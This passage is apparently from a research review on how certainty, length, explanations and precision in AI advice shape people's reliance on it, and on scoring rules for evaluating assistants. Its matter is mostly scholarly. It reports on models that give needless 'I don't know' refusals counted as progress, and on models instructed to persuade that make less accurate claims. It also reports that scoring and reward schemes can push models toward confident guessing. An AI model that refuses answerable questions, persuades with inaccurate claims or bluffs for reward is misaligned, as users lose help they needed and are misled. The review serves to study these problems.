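There is much less evidence about whether people are more likely to follow advice that recommends a specific action. The experiments on confidence and precision asked people for estimates and forecasts, not actions, so they don't test whether people would follow "Ring him on Tuesday and offer £2,000" more readily than "Talk to him soon about lending a smaller amount", which recommends nearly the same thing. Research on implementation intentions, which are plans for when and how to do something, gives some reason to expect that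 concrete steps help people carry out a decision, but it doesn't show whether they also make people more likely to accept a bad one.

The closest evidence on AI answers is about how actionable people think they are. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how actionable they found answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.56 to 5.14 when the answer was right, and from 2.91 to 5.32 when it was wrong. People can therefore find an answer easy to act on even when they would be better off ignoring it. The explanations gave reasons, not steps, so the study did not test the effect of naming a day or an amount.

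A matched-wording experiment could show whether concrete steps persuade people or only help them follow through. It would compare vague and concrete versions of good advice (lend £2,000) and bad advice (lend £6,000 and fall behind on the rent), measuring what people decide straight afterwards and what they have done a month later. If concrete steps change only the second measure, they help people act on decisions they have already made. If they also make people more likely to choose the £6,000 loan, people are partly persuaded by the detail.

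### Longer and more certain answers

Several experiments have tested these features in text from language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. The models are now old (the newest was a version of GPT-4o), but the experiment measured how readers respond to the text. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied whether the answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and whether the explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short or missing.

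People believed answers more when the model sounded more certain and when the answers were longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people who saw long explanations rated the right one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, and guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer in about 75% to 78% of such pairs.

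Steyvers and colleagues then tested the effect of matching the wording to those hidden probabilities. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording already matched, such as "I am sure" when the model's probability was high and "I am not sure" when it was low. In this subset, people's ratings were better calibrated and distinguished right from wrong answers better. Matching the wording to the model's probability may therefore be a better way to correct misleading confidence than removing expressions of confidence.

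Participants judged the model's answers more accurately when the wording matched, but the answers they picked themselves on the exam questions were no more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is useful only to someone who has another way to find the answer, and these participants had none. The sister can ring the bank if an assistant tells her it isn't sure about the early repayment fee.

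Warnings can also lower people's confidence whether the model is right or wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with the help of a language model that displayed its uncertainty in different ways. A display for the output as a whole lowered their confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, and a finer-grained one lowered it to 3.96. People were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the displays didn't significantly change that gap.

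### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Explanations should differ from mere confidence because a reader can check them. For example, someone who reads that clause 9 allows early repayment can look at clause 9. Three experiments report the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues used 12 factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. They used the same form of prompt to have ChatGPT write one explanation supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer, and presented the results as the work of a fictional assistant called Theta. Each answer appeared with or without its explanation, and with or without three links to real sources.

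Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants got advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the model's verdict, and others also saw its reasons. Separately, some people saw the model's judgment based on the photographs alone and its judgment based on the written specifications alone.

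In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve. The AI's answer was wrong on four, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it.

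| Experiment | What the researchers added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Explanation | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate verdicts on photographs and specifications | 70% → 75% | 58% → 64% |
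| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |

In each experiment, an ordinary one-sided explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers each time, so explanations might help people slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones, but neither Kim's team nor Mishra's found a statistically reliable difference between the two increases.

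The car experiment is a real example of the accuracy problem described earlier. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points because people became more willing to follow an adviser that was usually right. The formula gives the same figure (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3). Mishra and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct from incorrect advice.

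Separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications had a similar effect, but here the rise in accepting wrong advice was also statistically significant. This rise came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had arranged for the model to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so in this set of cars, agreement did not make the model more likely to be right. People still treated agreement as confirmation, and they made no use of disagreement.

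Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative. Their figures don't fully support this, since the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grew from 6 points with the bare answer to 16 with the one-sided argument. Showing people the model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%, so it did about as well as the two-sided argument by this measure. But each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. A 7-point difference, like the one between the bare answer and the two-sided argument, could easily be due to chance. The two-sided format is promising and needs a larger trial.

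The evidence for links is stronger. In Kim's experiment, links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and that difference was statistically significant. It helps that the links mostly led to accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When a wrong answer came with links, participants who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

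Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted these three answers 70% of the time and the other nine 83% of the time. The questions were different, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap. It is also worrying that people so often accepted answers with self-contradictory explanations.

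Explanations reduced people's interest in checking, as confidence did in Sah's study. Without links, adding an explanation lowered the share of people who said they were likely to ask Theta a follow-up question from 71% to 28% when its answer was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. A wrong explanation can therefore do harm that the acceptance rate doesn't measure, by making people less likely to ask a question that might have exposed the error.

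Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the persuasive style of these explanations is to blame. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations raised reliance on the predictions overall, but only the neutral version differed significantly from the prediction alone. Extreme persuasion had no further effect except to lengthen decision times. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any group, and an exploratory analysis found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Toning down the language would therefore not solve the problem, because neutral explanations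 also raised reliance without significantly improving accuracy.

Explanations don't always have a measurable effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. People reported nearly the same confidence in their decisions (5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7) and nearly the same reliance on the AI. These explanations may have had no effect, or people may not notice when an explanation sways them.

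### From political persuasion to advice

A conversation has room for dozens of claims, far more than an explanation of a paragraph or two. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such conversations persuasive. Across three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, participants in the main groups discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of a particular position, using one of several randomly assigned strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

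Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

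The same methods tended to make the claims less accurate. The share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 78% under other instructions and 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade people most, and used it to select replies from openly available models. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

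People seem more likely to have been persuaded by the number of claims than by false ones, and accuracy may have fallen because the number rose. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use evidence, and it is hard to find 25 solid facts in favour of one side of a policy.

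Only part of this carries over to advice, and the 10.6-point figure can't serve as an estimate for advice about loans or medicines. The models were instructed to persuade, while an assistant that the sister consults about a loan normally isn't. The participants hadn't asked for help and had nothing at stake in changing their minds about a policy. Someone who wants to be told what to do might change their mind more than they did, but someone with £6,000 at stake might examine the reasons more closely. The researchers could check the claims, but political positions have no established right answer, so the results don't show how the same methods would affect the uptake of right and wrong advice.

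The link between the number of claims and persuasion is more likely to carry over, because it agrees with Steyvers's result for length on factual questions. The risk in training a model to persuade is also more likely to carry over, because a developer who rewarded an assistant for uptake would be selecting replies in much the same way as Hackenburg's team did, even if nobody told the assistant to persuade anyone. Rewarding answers that raters prefer could have a similar effect if the raters like long, confident text.

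The matched-wording experiment can test this directly for advice. The researcher would write two versions of the case for lending £2,000 and two of the case for lending the full £6,000, one with three supporting claims and one with fifteen, and have someone check every claim. If the longer case for lending £6,000 persuades more people than the shorter one even when all fifteen claims are true, fact-checking the assistant won't be enough to protect the sister's rent.

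## Scoring precision without rewarding false precision

Fact-checking also doesn't show how useful a claim was. Suppose the brother finishes repaying the loan in month 15. An assistant that told the sister he would repay it "within the next ten years" was right but too vague to help her plan, while one that told her "11 to 12 months" was wrong by only about three months.

An evaluator who marks only correctness will prefer the first answer, and a developer who trains an assistant on those marks will get more answers like it. If the evaluator marks only detail, giving a point for every date or figure, the top-scoring reply will be something like "14 months and nine days", which an assistant can produce without knowing anything about the brother. Exact figures also raise uptake, so the sister would be more likely to believe the reply. A fair score has to count both how much a claim rules out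 and how far it is from the truth.

### Being right and being informative

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the choice of how precise an estimate to give as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarse estimate is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information. In three studies, people's preference rankings of estimates fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness.

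Yaniv and Foster (1997) recount in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the answer was 159. Only the wider range contained it, but 90% of participants preferred the narrower one.

Yaniv and Foster think people judge an error against the precision the speaker claimed. Their measure is

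(true value − midpoint of the range) / width of the range.

Suppose the true value is 159, and we divide the distance from an estimate's midpoint to the truth by the width of its range. For the estimate "120 to 140", the result is 29 / 20, or about 1.5. For "130 to 132", it is 28 / 2, or 14. The midpoints are almost equally far from the truth, but the second speaker claimed far more precision.

Advisers also have a reason to give answers that are too precise. Listeners can tell at once whether an answer is informative, but may not learn for months whether it was accurate. Ratings collected straight after a conversation therefore measure informativeness much better than accuracy.

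In one of the 1997 experiments, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of. The ranges contained the truth only 43% of the time, and the median participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Still, for a typical participant, the correlation between the width of a range and the size of the error was 0.76, so people knew roughly which of their answers were likely to be further off.

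Overconfidence probably explains part of the shortfall. Ackerman and Goldsmith, in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, add that people dislike giving uselessly coarse answers. Someone who has no idea when Disney released *Snow White* could be fairly sure only of "sometime between 1880 and 1970", and few people would give that answer. In their model, a speaker wants an answer to meet a minimum level of both confidence and informativeness. People who know too little to meet both often settle for an informative answer they aren't confident in, unless they are allowed to say "I don't know".

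Counting how often ranges contain the true value is a poor test by itself. An assistant asked for 95% ranges could score perfectly by answering "zero to one billion" to 19 questions out of 20 and giving a far too narrow range for the other.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an assistant gives the brother an 80% chance of repaying, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if he repays and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if he doesn't.

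The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an adviser gets the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose the adviser believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The adviser can't change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

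Many reasonable-looking scores don't have this property, including one that uses the plain difference between the probability and the result instead of its square. The table shows the score an assistant can expect under each rule when it believes an outcome is 80% likely.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
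| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the plain difference, the assistant does best by claiming to be certain. A developer who trained on that score would be teaching overconfidence.

The Brier score also rewards precision only when the adviser has evidence for it. If seven in ten sibling loans are repaid, an assistant that tells every user "70%" will average 0.21. An assistant that can sort borrowers into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of repaying and one with a 50% chance, will average 0.17 if it tells each user the figure for their borrower's group. A third assistant that gives out the same two numbers at random will average 0.25, which is worse than saying "70%" every time.

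These averages are informative only over many loans, and only when every assistant has answered the same questions. The questions must match because even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores worse, on average, on events with a probability near 50% than on events that are nearly certain.

### Scoring a range

For ranges, a standard tool is the interval score. If the adviser claims to be (1 − α) sure that the range contains the truth, the score is

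width + (2 / α) × distance by which the truth falls outside the range.

Lower scores are again better. An 80% range has an α of 0.2, so the score rises by one point for each month of the range's width and by 10 points for each month the outcome falls outside it.

| 80% range | Repaid in month 12 | Repaid in month 15 | Repaid in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 12 months | 1 | 31 | 121 |
| 8 to 20 months | 12 | 12 | 52 |
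| 1 to 120 months | 119 | 119 | 119 |

The narrow range is best if the brother repays on schedule, but if he takes 15 months it scores 1 + 10 × 3 = 31. The ten-year range scores badly in almost every case.

The interval score is proper too. If an assistant raises the top of its range by a month, it adds one point of width but saves about 10 points whenever repayment comes later than that. The change is worthwhile as long as the chance of later repayment is above one in ten. The same argument applies at the bottom, so the assistant does best by giving the range it believes has an 80% chance of being right, with 10% left out at each end.

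By this score, where lower is better, the people who preferred "140 to 150" members of the United Nations were right if both ranges claimed 80% confidence. The narrow range scores 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 and the wide one 250. At 95% confidence, a miss adds 40 points per country, so the narrow range scores 370 and the wide one scores better. The two ranges tie at 92.5% confidence. A range without a stated confidence can't be scored this way, so the evaluator has to ask the assistant how confident it is.

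The score is also in the units of the question, so an evaluator has to rescale a score in months of repayment and a score in pounds of rent before adding them, for instance by dividing each by a simple baseline forecast's score on the same question.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such tests encourage models to make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and scoring it as follows:

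- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- −*t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

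The same calculation gives the threshold for other scoring schemes. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers the model 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) is above 0.4, so the threshold is 70%.

Choosing the threshold means deciding how bad a wrong answer is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An evaluator of advice could at least set a few penalty levels. If the assistant wrongly says that the loan has no early repayment fee, the sister may lose £50, but a wrong answer about how many of her tablets are safe to take could put her in hospital.

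The scheme also gives zero to every kind of "I don't know". "I can't tell from what you've sent, but the bank has to give you the figure if you ask" is much better advice than a bare refusal, so graders have to score that difference separately.

### When every option is wrong

People sometimes ask an assistant to choose between bad options. If the sister asks whether to lend the rent money or put the £6,000 on her credit card, a good adviser will say "neither". Researchers have tested something similar by deleting the right answer from multiple-choice questions.

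In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. The last column of the table shows how often a model picked a wrong option while stating more than 80% confidence.

| Model | Right with the original options | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Confidently wrong after the change |
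|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 24% | 76% |

The fifth model, LLaMA-3, is missing from the table because its published figures don't add up. They include more confident errors than errors.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, picked a wrong option on about four questions in five. But its average confidence fell from 81% to 69% when the options no longer included the right answer, and most of its wrong choices had less than 80% confidence. It seems to have partly detected that the right answer was missing and picked an option anyway. An evaluator who counted only the wrong choices would miss that and rank GPT-5 below Mistral-7B.

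The wording of the escape option may also make the results look worse than they are. Most of the questions still contained enough information but lacked the right option, so a model that knew the answer and saw that it was missing had no accurate choice. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions with three other wordings: "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance". When it offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above", the models' behaviour shifted in inconsistent and often illogical ways. Most models declined more often when they could reason step by step before answering.

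Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, avoid the wording problem. They gave models 1,118 mathematics questions and told them to abstain if none of the options was valid. To rule out ignorance, they also analyzed separately the questions each model had always answered correctly when the right option was present. On those, GPT-5 still picked an invalid option 10% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked an invalid option 42% of the time, compared with 13% in mathematics.

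Changing the stated penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. Telling models that there might be no valid option helped much more. It cut invalid choices from 31% to 9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Users who ask "Which of these should I do?" rarely add that the right answer may be neither, so the 31% figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

Models also vary widely in how often they give a false answer when none of the options is right. When *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers and allowed models to reply that none was right, the eleven models gave a false answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every set of questions, but its rate ranged from 17% on one reading test to 54% on a set of difficult medical questions.

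### Testing whether extra digits carry information

An assistant that says "73%" may know no more than one that says "about 70%". The rounding test checks whether the extra precision is informative. A researcher collects many probabilities from one forecaster, calculates their average Brier score, then rounds them all and recalculates the score. If rounding makes the score worse, the lost digits carried information; otherwise, there is no evidence that they did.

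Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recommend adding numerical probabilities to verbal descriptions of uncertainty in foreign policy. They analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. When they rounded the numbers to match common verbal expressions, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts, the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

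How much rounding reduces a forecast's accuracy depends on the forecaster's skill. Lewis summarises the evidence in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. Sorting probabilities into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters significantly less accurate, although for typical forecasters the loss was only around 1% of their Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly reduced accuracy only for the best forecasters, called superforecasters, and rounding to the nearest 5% did not significantly reduce even theirs.

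Lewis argues that the rounding test is too weak to detect the information lost when a superforecaster's "12%" is rounded to "10%", and the arithmetic supports this. If 12% is the right probability, rounding it to 10% adds (0.12 − 0.10)² = 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Chance variation in the results is so much larger that a researcher would need about 8,300 independent forecasts of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The test can therefore show that the extra digits are informative, but it needs a very large sample to show that they are uninformative.

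Rounding also distorts probabilities near 0% or 100% more than those near 50%. Rounding 1% to 0% turns a small risk into an impossibility, while rounding 51% to 50% hardly matters. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes an alternative that converts each probability to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against), adds a little random noise, converts it back and rescores it. The researcher increases the noise until the score becomes significantly worse. The amount of noise needed shows how fine the forecaster's distinctions were.

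An evaluator can apply the same idea to an assistant's other numbers. If the assistant often gives repayment times such as "61.3 weeks", the evaluator can round them to whole weeks, then to the nearest five and ten weeks, and measure the error each time.

### Scoring advice in words

Assistants mostly use words such as "likely" or "might" instead of numbers. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* assesses political pundits' similarly vague forecasts using probabilities inferred from their wording. It is quicker to use a fixed scale that assigns each phrase a probability range. One in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten steps, including "better than even" for 50–60%, "likely" for 60–70%, "highly likely" for 80–90% and "almost certain" for 90–100%.

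Once an evaluator has assigned a probability to a hedging phrase, they can compare it with the truth, using the Brier score. They can also compare it with how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A hedge that matches this consistency is called faithful.

Suppose the assistant tells the sister that her contract is "likely" to allow early repayment without a fee, which the scale converts to 65%. The evaluator asks the same question 20 more times, and 19 of the answers (95%) agree with the first. The hedge is unfaithful because it makes the assistant sound less settled than it is. The evaluator then reads the contract and finds a fee. The 65% scores 0.42 and the 95% would have scored 0.90 (lower is better), so the unfaithful hedge was closer to the truth.

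Any model that makes the same mistake every time is consistent but wrong in this way. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* calculated Brier scores from how often a model's repeated answers to medical problems agreed, and found that models such as OpenAI's o1 were overconfident on problems they often got wrong. A faithful hedge helps the sister by showing how settled the model is, but she still needs to know how often settled answers are right.

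#### Whether models' hedges are faithful

Even if a model uses "likely" differently from most people, its hedges could be useful as long as it always uses the word the same way. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each model and hedge, they measured how consistent the model's answers were when it used that hedge.

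Within one set of questions, the hedges were fairly stable. For GPT-5, the average consistency behind a hedge on some questions predicted its consistency on others to within about 11 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied the same averages to a different set of questions, the error grew to 26 points. A stronger hedge also often meant little more than a weaker one. Models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 without the unhedged sentences.

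In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) compared the hedges models gave without being asked with whether their answers were correct. They asked five open-weight models (which anyone can download) 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions.

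About 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because the raters counted only phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges and treated "likely" as a plain statement. The models hedged more when they were wrong (25% of the time) than when they were right (11%). But given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, someone judging by the wording would pick out the wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The models also hedged wrong guesses about the incomplete questions hardly more than other wrong answers. This matters because people asking for advice leave things out. If the sister doesn't mention her savings, the assistant may assume she has some, and she probably won't be able to tell from its wording that it guessed.

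Models may fail to express uncertainty accurately because they can't turn a known probability into words, or because they lack an accurate estimate of their own uncertainty. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the first problem separately in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood, and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely it was and another for how certain the prediction was. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were within 8 percentage points, on average, of the values that experts assign to them. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to 0.57 when certainty was measured by the spread of the estimates, but every model defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of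 the data.

In an earlier study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models on exam questions and found that their verbal hedges were better calibrated than the percentages they stated or the probabilities they assigned to their own text. This more favourable result is compatible with the later one, because hedges can be better calibrated than the other two signals and still be poorly calibrated. Tao and colleagues also asked the models to express uncertainty and had another model interpret the wording, while Sadi and colleagues coded what models wrote without being asked to express uncertainty. An evaluator who wants to know what users see should use unprompted answers. If an AI judge reads the hedges, the evaluator also has to check how that judge treats hedged answers.

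Readers also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities. Its measure, Faithfulness Divergence, penalizes a confident error more heavily when readers would agree that the phrase sounded confident. The Brier score is less sensitive to that agreement.

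But this measure isn't proper, so it should not replace the Brier score in training. If readers agree closely that a phrase means probability *m*, the penalty is about (1 − *m*) / (2*m*) when the claim is true and *m* / (2(1 − *m*)) when it is false. An assistant that believes a claim is 80% likely then gets its best expected score by understating its confidence, with a phrase that readers take to mean 67%.

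### Catching an assistant that hedges everything

An assistant can avoid confident errors by never sounding confident. If Sadi's models had begun every answer with "I think", the share of wrong answers without a hedge would have fallen from 75% to zero, but the hedges would not have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators who report only confident errors, or only how often a model declines impossible questions, therefore encourage blanket hedging.

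Researchers can mistake unnecessary abstention for progress. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to decline when unsure. One of its examples asks what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The right answer was among the options, but the trained model chose "I don't know" because the question supposedly lacked context. The paper presents this as a correct abstention that shows reduced hallucination, even though the response failed to help anyone who needed the answer.

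One remedy is to report the share of questions the assistant answered (coverage) alongside the share of those answers that were wrong (selective risk). Suppose assistant A answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while assistant B answers only the 20 easiest and gets 19 right. B's selective risk is 5% and A's is 20%, but B left 80 questions unanswered. Abstention scoring combines coverage and selective risk.

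| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | A: 80 right, 20 wrong | B: 19 right, 1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 18 |
| 75% | 3 | 20 | 16 |
| 90% | 9 | −100 | 10 |

B's caution helps only when errors would do serious harm. B might be the better assistant for questions about drug doses and the worse one for questions about household bills.

Another way to catch blanket hedging is to mix questions the assistant can answer with similar ones it can't. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* includes a strict version of this test. A model gets credit for a group of questions only if it finds every answer that is present and declines every question whose answer is missing, so a model that declined everything would score zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30% of the groups, and five of the eleven models passed none.

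For hedges in words, the evaluator can compare how often they appear on right and wrong answers. If an assistant says "probably" equally often on both, the word doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. For numerical hedges, the evaluator can use the Brier score, where lower is better. If 70% of loans are repaid, an assistant that gives every loan a 50% chance of repayment scores 0.25, while one that gives every loan a 70% chance scores 0.21.

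### Stating how easily a number would change

Many careful advisers round their numbers to avoid seeming to know more than they do, which Lewis argues throws away information. Someone who thinks there is a 12% chance of famine in a country but writes "10%" introduces an error of a sixth into every later calculation that uses the figure. "Fairly unlikely" is worse, because readers interpret it in different ways. In both cases, the reader can't tell whether the estimate came from a month of research or a moment's thought.

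Lewis suggests giving the precise number together with its resilience, which is how much the adviser expects it to change with more work or information. For example, a forecaster could say "12%, but after another five hours I'd expect to move by six points". An assistant could tell the sister, "I'd put it at 80%, but his bank statements could move me to 95% or down to 50%."

This is consistent with the case against false precision. The assistant needs evidence to say "He will repay in month 11" because that rules out every other month. "There is an 80% chance that he will repay" leaves every outcome possible, but the sister might take the 80% as a well-researched figure. The second half of the sentence prevents this, and she also learns from it what to ask her brother for.

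An evaluator can test resilience by supplying the bank statements. Over many cases, the assistant's estimates should move about as far as it predicted, and the rises and falls should cancel out on average. If 80% is the right estimate and the statements will move it to either 95% or 50%, then they should move it to 95% two times in three, since 95 × 2/3 + 50 × 1/3 = 80. If an assistant's estimates fall on average when it sees the evidence, its first estimates were too high.

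Current models may need to give resilience as a number, because Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found them poor at expressing it in words. The extra sentence this takes isn't always worth reading. Lewis points out that someone going into town can just say they will be back in "quarter of an hour-ish".

### Claims that no outcome will settle

All of these scores except faithfulness and resilience need a true answer to compare with the claim, and much personal advice has none. Before scoring, an evaluator has to separate a recommendation such as "Ring him on Tuesday" from any forecast in the same sentence, then mark the recommendation on whether it is a sensible step.

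Other claims can't be checked because the event they depend on never happens. For example, the assistant might estimate an 80% chance that a loan will be repaid, but the sister then refuses to make the loan. For such cases, Lewis suggests comparing the estimate with a better estimator's instead of with the truth. The assistant could predict what a panel of experienced debt advisers would say after seeing the same file, and the evaluator could then ask them. This measures agreement with the panel, so its value depends on how good the panel's judgment is.

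No outcome will ever show whether a moral claim such as "You owe him this" was right, but asking the same question repeatedly can show whether the assistant overstates its certainty. If it says that refusing would "definitely" be selfish, but reaches that verdict in only 11 of 20 answers, then "definitely" is too strong, whichever verdict is right. If it reached the same verdict all 20 times, it would be consistent but could still be wrong.

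## Using readers, experts and AI judges to rate advice

When no outcome can show whether advice was good, evaluators can ask people to rate it. Ratings are quick to collect and work for any kind of answer. But people can be wrong about which advice helps, even when they have just tried it.

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, had adults play a game after reading advice from previous players. Across studies with a total of 8,693 participants, advice from the best players helped no more than advice from other players. People who received the best players' advice thought it had helped them more, although nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players wrote more advice, and recipients apparently took the greater amount as a sign that the advice was better.

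Those recipients could see at most how they had played with the advice they got, not how they would have played with someone else's.

### What each kind of rater can tell

| Rater | What a rating can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
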